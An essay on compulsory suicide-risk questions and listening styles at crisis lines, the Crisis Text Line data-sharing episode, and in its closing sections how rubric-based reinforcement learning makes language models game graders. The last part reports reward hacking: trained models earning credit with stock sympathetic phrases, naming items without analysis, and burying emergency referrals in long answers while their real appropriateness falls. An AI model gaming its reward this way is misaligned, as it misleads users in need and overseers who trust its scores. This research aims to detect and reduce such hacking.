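A center that makes questions compulsory needs a way to check whether counselors ask them. *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content* (Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, 2015) contains the form that the research institute RAND designed for listening to calls in California.

Suppose a caller says in her first minute that she has been thinking about suicide. The rater marks "yes" for current thoughts, then records in three more columns whether the counselor asked, whether the caller offered the information, and whether the counselor explored it, meaning he asked at least one follow-up question. The rater can then tell a counselor who didn't ask because the caller had already told him from one who didn't find out. A counselor who hears the disclosure and changes the subject gets a "no" under "explored".

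The form then lists the signs for the four areas, and the rater checks each one that either person mentions. Such a checklist can easily go wrong. On this one, the headings for capability and intent are swapped compared with the Lifeline's standards, so a center that totaled the checks under each heading could train its counselors on the wrong topic.

On later pages, the rater judges the whole call. The rater chooses one of three levels for rapport, considering such things as whether the counselor rushed and whether he had "a natural not scripted use of skills". The rater also scores how much empathy the counselor showed, from "not at all" to "a lot", with "it must be hard for you" given as an example. Thistle's coaches would have recognized that phrase, but RAND's rater can't just check that it occurred.

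Judgments like these are harder to agree on. Two raters scored the same 18 calls during testing:

| Item | How often the raters agreed |
|---|---|
| Past suicide attempt | 94% |
| Past suicidal thoughts | 89% |
| Current suicidal thoughts | 80% |
| Quality of referrals | 94% |
| Collaborative problem-solving | 72% |
| Rapport | 50% |

Raters who picked one of the three rapport levels at random would agree a third of the time, so 50% agreement is not impressive. The sample was small, and RAND revised the form afterward, so later agreement may have been better. Still, a center that kept only the most reliable items would keep the questions and drop rapport, which is a large part of what a crisis line offers. Centers would do better to record both and not base anyone's pay or job on a single rapport score.

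### Did counselors start asking?

In 2014, RAND's raters used the form on 241 calls to ten California crisis lines, only some of which belonged to the Lifeline. *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) reports that counselors asked 69% of callers about current suicidal thoughts, 25% about recent thoughts and 21% about past attempts.

The first figure is higher than the roughly 50% in Mishara's study, so the standards may have had some effect. But the two studies covered different centers, and the California counselors knew that someone might be listening. The other two figures are low for questions that the Lifeline recommended asking every caller. Many counselors seem to have treated only the first question as required.

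*Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines* (Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues, 2016) found that the centers also varied widely in how often they asked. Callers to Lifeline members were more likely to become less distressed during the call than callers to other centers. The Lifeline's standards may not be the reason, since its members may have had better funding or more experienced staff.

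Germany's main crisis line requires no standard risk assessment and prefers to let callers lead the conversation, so a survey of its counselors gives some idea of what counselors do without a rule. Heinz, Mergl and colleagues (2019), in *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, asked them when they pose concrete questions about suicide. Of the 887 whose answers were broken down, one said "in every call". About a quarter waited for the caller to mention suicide, and most of the rest asked when they became suspicious or as the evidence mounted.

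Only about one in ten of the line's counselors took part, and they reported their own habits. The results suggest that training can partly replace a rule. Among counselors who felt very well informed about suicide, 60% asked as soon as they became suspicious, compared with 36% of those who felt well informed. But a counselor who asks only when suspicious will miss a caller who hides her suicidal thoughts well.

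### The ASIST trial

The best test of training is a 2013 randomized trial by Madelyn Gould and her colleagues. It tested Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a workshop that many crisis centers use. Lifeline centers received the training at different times, so the researchers could compare trained counselors with those who had only their center's usual training. Observers listened to calls at 17 centers and rated what counselors did and how callers changed.

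Callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counselors were more likely to end the call less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. These were four of the seven changes the observers rated. The training also improved six of 23 measures of what counselors did. If the training had had no effect, about one measure would probably have looked significant by chance, so six is fairly good evidence of a real change.

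However, SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary by a suicide prevention center, reports that the trained counselors were no more likely than the others to ask the risk questions about past attempts or current plans. Observers did not rate them as more empathic either. They did keep callers on the phone longer, explore their reasons for living and their mixed feelings about dying, and talk about friends or relatives who could help.

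The trial is therefore good evidence for the training but not for compulsory questions. It isn't much evidence against the questions either, because the observers mainly measured callers' mood and behavior by the end of the call. Asking about suicide helps most in the few calls where the answer reveals an emergency, and an average change in mood could easily fail to show that benefit.

### The current 988 rules

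The 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) replaced both the 2007 standards and a 2011 policy on callers at imminent risk. Counselors must still ask about suicide in every conversation, now including texts and chats, but the three recommended questions have become two required ones. The first is about suicidal thoughts in the past few days, including today. The second is "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?"

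If a caller answers "yes" to the first question, the counselor must carry out a safety assessment, exploring the essential items in the four areas and the others only when they seem relevant. If the caller answers "yes" to the second, the counselor must find out whether an attempt is in progress. The question about past attempts has moved from the opening questions to the assessment, so counselors no longer have to ask it of callers who have no suicidal thoughts.

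The guide to the policy, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages. Counselors can use their own words if they get the same information. This kind of rule would have suited the Thistle agent who refused to recite the closing question but always checked that the caller needed nothing else.

The network now has more than 200 centers and received about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025, according to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors. The main federal measures of capacity are the number of contacts, the share answered and the waiting time. A center could do well on all three without asking anyone about suicide. The Lifeline relies on monitoring to check the conversations themselves, and centers must agree to it under the *988 Suicide & Crisis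 Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025).

The results of 988 are little evidence of whether the compulsory question about suicide works, because the question had already been compulsory for 15 years when 988 launched. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) reports that after the launch, there were 4,400 fewer suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 than researchers had projected, a difference of 11%. The difference was 18% in the states that used 988 most. If 988 was the cause, more likely explanations are that the new number was easier to remember and that there was more money for staff.

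### Can a compulsory question become a ritual?

A counselor could ask about suicide in a flat voice, note the answer and move on. Joiner and colleagues anticipated this and said counselors need not go through every item in a "rote, survey-like manner". Mishara's figures suggest this is a real danger, since counselors often learned of a caller's suicidal thoughts and then did not ask the next question.

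A counselor can act on the answer to a required question even when the question is asked mechanically, but a mechanical "it must be hard for you" does very little for the caller. A supervisor can tell the two kinds of required step apart by asking what the worker would do differently if the caller gave a different answer. A different answer to the question about self-harm could lead the counselor to call an ambulance, while the sympathetic phrase may not get an answer at all.

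Some evidence also suggests that the assessment doesn't spoil the conversation for most callers. Psychiatric News (2025) describes interviews with callers about two weeks after Lifeline counselors had identified them as suicidal through a risk assessment. Nearly 72% said the call had helped a lot, and another 26% said it had helped a little. Callers who found the questions off-putting may have hung up early or declined the interview, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

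A truthful answer can also have consequences the caller doesn't want. Under the policy, a counselor who believes a caller is about to attempt suicide and can't persuade her to accept help must send emergency services without her consent. Gould and colleagues studied 491 calls from 2012 in which counselors judged the risk to be imminent. Counselors reported that callers agreed to at least one step to keep themselves safe in 76.4% of the calls, and that emergency services were sent without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%.

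Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report by a peer support organization, argues that policies at 988 and many other crisis lines compromise callers' safety, privacy and autonomy. A caller who fears a visit from the police has a reason to answer "no" to a compulsory question, and that answer then falsely reassures the counselor. To reduce this problem, the 988 rules make involuntary intervention a last resort and require a supervisor to review each case. Whether callers know about and trust these limits probably matters as much as how the counselor words the question.

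Counselors also adapt the rules. *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* (Schoenherr, 2026) reports on interviews with 28 crisis line workers in Missouri. They sometimes stretched the recommended call limits or altered a safety plan to suit the caller. Like many of the changes Thistle's agents made, these seem to have served the rules' purpose, though the account comes from the workers themselves.

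### Referrals and no-suicide contracts

Some required steps do more to protect the worker than to help the caller. A counselor might give out a clinic's phone number mainly so that the record shows a referral. This practice, sometimes called defensive referral, is hard to prove because it depends on the counselor's motive. It is easier to check whether the caller could use the referral.

In the California calls, about 30% of callers needed a referral, and RAND's raters judged half of those referrals to be limited. Acosta and colleagues give three common reasons: the caller needed something outside the counselor's usual knowledge, the center's directory was out of date or hard to use, or the community had no suitable service. None of these suggests that counselors were covering themselves. A checklist that only recorded whether a referral was given would have hidden all three problems. On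 RAND's form, the lowest rating is for a counselor who gives information without checking whether any of it would be useful.

The 988 network requires centers to update their referral lists at least once a year, which deals with only one of these problems. The network's administrator told GAO that counselors at the national backup centers know less about local services. Some centers also can't refer people directly to a provider or help them make an appointment, according to Innovations Institute's *Beyond the 988 Call* (2026).

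A no-suicide contract is a clearer example of a step that can be completed without achieving much. The counselor asks the caller to promise not to attempt suicide, often for a set period. In a 1997 study of two suicide prevention centers, summarized by Jaycox and colleagues, Mishara and Marc Daigle found that volunteers obtained this promise in 68% of calls, while the urgency of the caller's suicidal state fell in 27%. If both figures refer to the same calls, at least 41% of calls ended with a contract but no visible reduction in urgency.

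That doesn't prove the promises were useless, since some callers may have kept them. But a caller can make the promise just to end the conversation, and the counselor may then stop asking. In 2006, Joiner co-wrote an article arguing against these contracts and proposing that patients commit to treatment instead.

Crisis lines now emphasize the safety plan more, which the counselor and caller write together. It lists the caller's warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact, professional help, and ways to make her surroundings safer. A counselor can fill in a safety plan as mechanically as a contract, but he needs information from the caller to do it, and she can use the plan after hanging up.

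### Asking is different from predicting

Some services go further and turn the answers into a risk score. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff not to use risk scales, or categories such as low, medium and high, to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. Staff should instead assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

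The problem is largely arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 callers will attempt suicide in the next month. A form that correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags a fifth of the other 990 will flag 206 people. Only about 4% of those 206 will make an attempt, and so will two of the callers the form labels low-risk. A center that helped only flagged callers would turn those two away.

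This objection applies to the Lifeline's table of risk levels if a center uses it to decide who deserves help, but not to asking whether a caller is thinking about suicide or has already harmed herself today, because her answers describe her present situation. Joiner and colleagues also warned that assigning a risk level should not take precedence over making an empathic connection.

A crisis line has to make some judgments about the future, since a counselor may have to decide within minutes whether to send an ambulance. But much of the help that the 988 Lifeline offers doesn't depend on a score. Under its standards, anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours must be offered two follow-up conversations, the first within about three days.

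## Which ways of listening help people in crisis?

Asking about suicide takes up only a small part of a crisis call. For the rest, the counselor has to decide how to listen and when to start suggesting things. Researchers have studied what counselors do differently in conversations that go well, and their results support empathy more clearly than they support the standard techniques for showing it.

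### Judging empathy and counting techniques

Mishara's team, which found that counselors often didn't ask about suicide, also examined how callers changed by the end of those 1,431 monitored calls. Callers did better when observers rated the counselor higher on empathy and respect, and on two broader scales, "supportive approach and good contact" and "collaborative problem solving". Active listening made no significant difference.

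The researchers built the broader scales with factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping behaviors that tend to occur together. In collaborative problem-solving, the counselor finds out about the caller's problem and works toward a plan, while in active listening callers work out their own.

The result is surprising because active listening is supposed to convey empathy. It is possibly explained by the fact that an observer can count listening techniques without judging whether they worked. Suppose a caller says his brother has stopped answering his messages, and the counselor replies, "It sounds like you're feeling sad." That counts as a reflection even if the caller is clearly furious, but an observer who rates empathy can take the misreading into account.

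Observers' judgments have a different weakness, because an observer who hears a caller calm down may rate the counselor's empathy higher. The ratings would then correlate with good outcomes even if empathy had no effect.

The caller could also be the cause of the counselor's behavior. It is easier to be warm with a friendly caller, and a caller who already feels a little better is more able to make a plan. Mishara's team recommended recruiting empathic helpers and training them in evidence-based methods, which makes most sense if the counselor's behavior causes the improvement. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), a companion paper, found that centers varied greatly in how they helped callers and how well, so counselors' behavior probably doesn't depend on the caller alone.

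A change in a caller during one call appears to be related to how they fare in the following weeks. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls and 380 of them again within three weeks. Callers' intent to die, as measured at the end of the call, was the strongest predictor of later suicidality.

### A study that favored non-directive helpers

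The study that counted no-suicide contracts, published a decade earlier, seems to contradict the finding on active listening. *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers* (Mishara and Daigle, 1997) compared directive helpers with "Rogerian" ones, named after the psychologist Carl Rogers, who thought a therapist should accept what clients say and avoid steering them.

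Observers listened to 617 calls at two suicide prevention centers in Quebec. The ethics committees had forbidden recording, so the observers put each of the volunteers' 66,953 responses into one of 20 categories as they heard it. A statistical program then sorted the calls into two groups, Rogerian and directive. In the 391 Rogerian calls, volunteers more often expressed acceptance or approval, or left a sentence such as "You felt..." unfinished. In the directive calls, they asked more questions and gave more information and advice.

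Callers' depressed mood eased in 64 of 390 Rogerian calls (16%) and 21 of 224 directive ones (9%). Callers also agreed to a no-suicide contract more often in Rogerian calls (72% versus 61%), although such a promise is weak evidence that a caller is safer. The urgency of the suicidal crisis fell about equally often in both groups. Heavy use of Rogerian responses was associated with a larger fall in urgency, but only among callers who were not long-term repeat callers.

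The two studies' findings conflict less than their labels suggest. Reflection, a core technique of active listening, was more common in the directive calls. The Rogerian calls differed mainly in showing more acceptance and approval, which sounds closer to the "supportive approach" that did well in the 2007 study. Both results would make sense if callers benefit more from feeling accepted than from hearing their own words reflected.

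Even the Rogerian calls contained a lot of direction, because volunteers had to assess the risk and seek a contract in every call. Mishara and Daigle therefore warn against using a Rogerian style alone. A counselor may have to give an order, such as "Put down the gun".

The cause is uncertain here too. The centers taught no particular style, so volunteers may have adapted theirs to the caller. Remarks like "Speak louder, I can't hear you" were more common in directive calls, and a volunteer who has to say that is probably already having a difficult conversation. Mishara and Daigle saw ethical problems with experimentally varying the help that suicidal callers get. The later ASIST trial largely avoided these problems by varying when centers received extra training.

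### What better text counselors did

A text line keeps a record of every word, so researchers can study far more conversations than they could listen to. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) analyzed 80,885 conversations that 408 counselors had on a text line over one year. They don't name the service, but they thank Bob Filbin, who was Crisis Text Line's chief data scientist.

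After each conversation, the service asked, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" About 19% of texters answered, and the researchers counted a conversation as successful if the texter said they felt better. Among the 113 counselors with more than 15 rated conversations of at least 30 messages, they compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful. Success rates ranged from 66% to 86% in the top group and from 42% to 59% in the bottom group.

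Even an excellent counselor will sometimes fail to help, so a counselor's average is more informative than any single conversation. But 16 conversations are too few for luck to even out completely. A counselor who helps 62% of texters in the long run could easily score 50% or 74%, so some counselors probably ended up in the wrong group. The top group does not seem to have had easier cases, since both groups dealt with a similar mix of problems and took the person at the front of the queue equally often.

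To find generic replies, Althoff and colleagues measured how much the words in different messages overlapped, giving rare words more weight. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 0 for messages with no shared words and 1 for messages with the same words in the same proportions. Without the weighting, "that sounds hard" and "that sounds lonely" would score 0.67, because they share two of their three words. The weighting lowers this score because "that" and "sounds" are common words.

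The researchers looked at the counselor's reply after a texter first explained the problem, and counted how many other replies closely resembled it. The better counselors' replies had fewer near-copies. This may be partly because the better counselors also wrote longer replies, which are less likely to resemble others by chance.

Generic replies were also about as common in conversations that ended well as in those that ended badly. If they did much harm by themselves, they should have been more common in the bad ones. They may instead be a sign that a counselor puts in less effort throughout.

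The next table compares how the two groups replied to nearly identical opening explanations.

| Counselor's reply | More successful counselors | Less successful counselors |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | About 16 words | About 12 words |
| Checks understanding ("that sounds like...") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Asks about suicide | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks the texter or shows appreciation | 6.3% | 2.4% |
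| Uses hedges such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Reacts with surprise ("oh, this sounds really awful") | 3.3% | 2.8% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The better counselors used several recognizable kinds of sentence more often, but their replies as a whole were less alike. Because the researchers found these sentences with a simple search for set wordings, a manager could turn the table into a scorecard. But even the better counselors checked their understanding in only about one in eight of these replies, so a scorecard that required it every time would fail most of them.

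Texters who explained their problem in few words were less likely to feel better afterward. All counselors tended to write more than these texters did, especially the better counselors. This conflicts with advice in Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations*, which tells counselors to match the texter's length, tone and pace, and to be brief with someone who is terse. The two analyses addressed different questions, since Crisis Text Line looked at which messages felt genuine to texters. A counselor may also need to write more at first to find out what is wrong, and can match the texter later.

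Althoff and colleagues measured adaptation by dividing each conversation into fifths and comparing counselors' words in conversations that ended well with those in conversations that ended badly. The words were similar at the start and then became less so, with a much larger change for the better counselors. The researchers take this to mean that good counselors notice when a conversation is going badly and change their approach. That is plausible, but counselors may also have used different words because texters were telling them different things.

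Finally, a statistical model divided the conversations into five stages by vocabulary: introductions, introducing the problem, exploring it, solving it and wrapping up. Counselors' typical words included "painful" in the second stage and "hobbies" in the fourth. In conversations of similar length, the better counselors moved through the second stage faster and spent more time on problem-solving. This agrees with the 2007 finding on collaborative problem-solving. But some of them may have moved on sooner only because the texter had explained the problem clearly, so the result is not a good reason to hurry counselors along.

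Together, these habits predict the outcome only weakly. The researchers trained a program to tell good conversations from bad ones using the first 80% of the messages. Given one of each, the program picked the good one 61% of the time based on the counselor's habits, including message length, tone, check questions and time in each stage. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adding the counselor's words raised the program's accuracy to 65%, and adding the texter's raised it to 71%.

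### Replies that sound scripted

Some people who contact crisis lines complain that the replies sound scripted. The largest collection of such complaints comes from Shout, a British text line staffed by volunteers. *Listening to Shout user feedback at scale* (Piwek, 2026) analyzed nearly 40,000 comments from 2024 and 2025. Of the texters who commented, 84% had found the conversation helpful. About 10% of the negative comments, or roughly 600, described the conversation as robotic or impersonal. The survey was optional, and Piwek notes that satisfied texters may have been more likely to answer.

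Mental Health Innovations, the charity that runs Shout, then checked how closely volunteers' replies matched the example messages it gives them. The more a volunteer relied on the examples, the more likely the texter was to call the conversation robotic and rate it unhelpful. This is more direct evidence against stock wording than Althoff's, because it links the wording to individual conversations. However, the examples are meant for volunteers who feel stuck, so difficult conversations could lead volunteers to use more of them and also leave texters dissatisfied.

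Complaints about robotic replies jumped shortly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and have kept rising, although Shout doesn't use AI to carry out conversations. Texters who know that a chatbot can write sympathetic messages may have become quicker to suspect that they are texting with one. Shout responded with workshops to help volunteers write in their own voice and software that flags conversations likely to seem robotic, so that staff can advise the volunteer.

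Interviews show more clearly what people mean by "scripted". LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, interviewed 39 young adults in Oregon who had had suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a text line. One called the conversations "repetitive and scripted". Another could tell that counselors were going through a list of things they had to ask and say, which suggests that required questions can sound like a ritual to some texters. A third asked a counselor not to suggest breathing exercises because they didn't help him, but the counselor sent him some anyway. Different wording would not have improved that message, because the counselor had ignored what he said.

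Several of the people LaForge and colleagues interviewed felt that counselors hurried them toward solutions and resources, but the better counselors in Althoff's study spent more time on problem-solving. LaForge and colleagues suggest that good counselors can move on early because they build rapport quickly and well. If so, a counselor who moves on just as early without that rapport will seem to be rushing.

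Phone callers make similar complaints. For *Put your personality into the call*, Trail, O'Gorman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 Australian men who had used helplines. One joked that whatever the counselor was reading from could have been emailed to him. Another asked for the counselor's name and felt disconnected when he learned that counselors weren't allowed to give it. Thistle required agents to give their names, so requiring names and forbidding them can both hinder a call.

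Both groups of interviewees were small and had volunteered, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Coady, Lainchbury and colleagues (2022), in *What twitter can tell us about user experiences of crisis text lines*, give a rough comparison based on 776 tweets by 568 people. In 28 tweets (3.6%), people complained of replies that were insincere or didn't fit the problem, including robotic or scripted ones, while 162 (20.9%) complained of long waits and 279 (35.9%) expressed general approval. People who tweet about a crisis line are unlikely to be typical of its users, but a service with limited money might help more people by answering sooner than by making its replies sound less scripted.

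### How crisis conversations became material for customer service software

Crisis Text Line's conversations were also valuable to a business that wanted to help companies talk to their customers. In 2016, the nonprofit's website promised researchers that it would "never ever ever" allow commercial use of its data, according to *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (Reierson, 2024). Reierson, a former volunteer who campaigns to reform the organization, found that the promise was gone by July 2017. That November, the nonprofit's chief executive, Nancy Lublin, started a company called Loris with the board's permission. In January 2018, Loris got a license to use the conversations with identifying details removed. Lublin ran both organizations, and the nonprofit owned part of Loris.

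Loris began with the idea of coaching businesses in communication, then turned to software that analyzes customer service chats and suggests replies. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes the company as saying in 2021 that intelligence from "nearly 200 million messages" was at the core of its AI. The company later said its AI had "evolved" to include data from online shopping and other businesses.

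Politico reported on the arrangement on January 28, 2022. Crisis Text Line at first defended it, pointing out that it removed personal details and that texters agreed to its terms of service. It sent those terms in an automatic reply to each texter's first message, and critics doubted that someone in a crisis could give meaningful consent that way. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected to any commercial use of such private messages, however thoroughly Crisis Text Line had removed personal details.

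Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement three days after the report. It said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data and would make its own terms clearer, and that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. Danah Boyd, a founding board member, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that the board had concluded it was wrong to share texters' data. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the nonprofit's consent practices.

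The privacy objection would stand even if the data had made customer service much better. Such software may also fail to pass on much of a good counselor's skill. It could remind an agent to check that she has understood the customer, which Althoff's better counselors did more often. But if it offers many agents the same sympathetic sentence, it produces the generic replies those counselors tended to avoid.

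Deleting the conversations would not necessarily remove what the software had already learned from them. Contentsquare, which analyzes how customers use websites, acquired Loris in August 2025, according to Homebrew's *LorisAI Acquired By Contentsquare* (2025).

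## How does training against a transcript grader produce stock phrases?

An agent can ignore a sentence that software suggests, but nobody edits the replies of a language model that answers people directly. How the model talks depends on its training. If a grader scores its replies against a list, a sympathetic sentence can earn the model credit, just as it did for an agent at Thistle.

### The usual reward

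The grader gives each criterion in the rubric a verdict, 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, and each criterion has a weight. The usual reward is the share of the total weight that the reply earns. With verdicts s and weights w for m criteria, it is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Some rubrics also give negative weights to things a reply should avoid. These weights reduce the numerator of the score, while the denominator includes only the positive weights.

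Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a debt collector is suing her, that she is exhausted, and that she has decided to stop opening letters from the court. She needs to know that she could lose automatically if she misses the deadline to respond. A soothing reply might be "That sounds exhausting. Protecting your peace is a healthy choice. A debt counselor can support you, the letters can wait, and I'm here if you want to talk more." A blunt one might be "That sounds exhausting, but please answer the court by the date on the letter, or you could lose the case automatically." The rubric has five criteria with equal weights:

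| Criterion | Soothing reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Validates her feelings | 1 | 1 |
| Names a referral | 1 | 0 |
| Affirms her choice | 1 | 0 |
| Offers further help | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the right advice | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

If the policy wrote both replies in the same group, training would make the soothing one more likely and the blunt one less likely. The policy would then mention the deadline less often, even though the rubric gives credit for mentioning it.

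Giving the right advice a larger weight would fix this example. If it counted five times as much as each other criterion, the blunt reply would score 0.67 and the soothing one 0.44. But weights help less when the list is long. If one vital criterion counts triple alongside 29 ordinary ones, a reply that misses only that one still scores 0.91.

### Why the policy learns the cheap phrases first

The policy can meet some criteria without understanding the problem. The grader gives 0.2 for "That sounds exhausting" and 0.2 for the right advice, but the first needs only a hint that the user is tired, while the second needs some knowledge of how courts work.

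A simplified model shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a reply meets a criterion, and suppose that training can adjust each criterion's p separately, on the log-odds scale that language models use for their choices. The push toward meeting a criterion is then proportional to w × p × (1 − p). If the untrained policy validates feelings in 30% of its replies and gives the right advice in 2%, the pushes are

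- validation: 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.042
- right advice: 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.004

The push toward validation is about eleven times as strong as the push toward the right advice, because the training program learns by comparing replies to the same message. A group of eight replies has a 94% chance of including some that validate her feelings and some that don't. It has only a 15% chance of including any with the right advice, and when none has it, the program can't learn to favor that advice from the comparison.

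Once nearly every reply validates feelings, p is close to 1 and the push toward validation fades. The policy can then learn to give the right advice more often, provided it already gives it sometimes. But the validating sentence stays, because it still adds 0.2 to the score. A real rubric may also have dozens of easy criteria for the policy to learn first, and training may end before it learns much beyond them.

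### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions with rubrics of roughly 20 to 30 criteria, using the weighted sum as the reward. It then tested the model on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with two kinds of criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. These played no part in the training.

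Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the intended quality stays the same or falls. A developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the training had worked.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call 911.

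A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the scoring, but it agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The researchers also had two judge models compare pairs of answers without a rubric. When the judges had a clear preference, one chose the untrained model's medical answer 66% of the time and the other chose it 94% of the time. A larger model with eight billion parameters got worse in the same way, with its appropriateness score falling from 62.5 to 29.5.

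The researchers could foresee the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. The two right-hand columns show results for alternative rewards that group the criteria.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
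| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, dropping the key advice lowers the score by no more than rewording raises it. An answer that drops the advice but names one more item would score about six points higher, if the two effects add. Naming an item is the medical equivalent of a stock phrase because it earns credit for words that show little thought.

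### Grouping the criteria

The alternative rewards make it harder for an answer to compensate for missing important criteria by meeting easy ones. The researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as the steps of deciding how urgent a case is. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the full version, a model also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains.

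The clause can change which reply wins, as the example of the court letters shows. Suppose one group contains validation and the right advice, and the other contains the referral, the affirmation and the offer of help. The soothing reply fails the first group but gets full credit for the second, so it still wins, 0.6 to 0.4. If a clause voids the second group when a reply encourages her to ignore the court, the soothing reply scores 0 and the blunt one still scores 0.4.

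The researchers compared these rewards with several simpler changes:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
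| Groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall mark after reading the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length was not the main problem. Giving critical criteria larger weights didn't help either. Grouping the criteria did help, and it accounted for most of the recovery even without failure clauses. But a grader that read the same list and gave one overall mark worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

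Even the best of these rewards recovered less than 40% of the loss. They still add the groups' scores together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. The answers also remained more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

The same model scored much higher on appropriateness, 66.3, when the researchers trained it to imitate good answers instead of using reinforcement learning. Its coverage was about as high as with the grouped rubric. Each answer it imitated was the best of six according to a rubric, so the checklists were useful for choosing examples, even though using them as a reward did damage. However, imitation made the model worse at a test of difficult science questions.

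### Where judges preferred the trained model

The researchers also used the weighted sum to train models for science, dialogue and writing. The next table shows how often the two judges, working without a rubric, preferred the trained model when they had a clear preference.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34% | 6% |
| Science | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | 76% | 55% |
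| Writing | 100% | 99% |

These results are good evidence that rubric training doesn't always make replies worse. The rubrics for dialogue and writing also gave less credit for simply naming an item, which earned 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue, and too little in writing to distinguish from zero.

Judges preferred the trained model's replies in dialogue, but its score on four general criteria, such as adapting to the user's situation, fell by 7.1 points, mostly because the replies contained repetition or unnecessary material. The judges apparently thought the replies were worth the extra reading. A person in distress might not, but the test used general requests to a chatbot, so it can't show whether that's true. On writing tasks, the score on the same criteria rose by 16 points, and the researchers don't know why.

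### When the grader is wrong and when the rubric is incomplete

A bad reply can get a high score because the grader credits it with something it doesn't do. A better grader would correct that problem, but it wouldn't help when a reply meets every criterion it gets credit for and is bad in a way the rubric doesn't cover.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model against either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. After every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. On medical questions, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong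 one.

The graders made three kinds of error, each accounting for about a third of the total. They accepted replies that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the reply only implied, or accepted a statement on roughly the right topic. Graders could easily make the same errors with sympathy. A criterion might require a reply to acknowledge that the user's brother has stopped answering her messages. If the grader accepts "family can be so difficult", the policy can earn credit with the same phrase for almost any user who has relatives.

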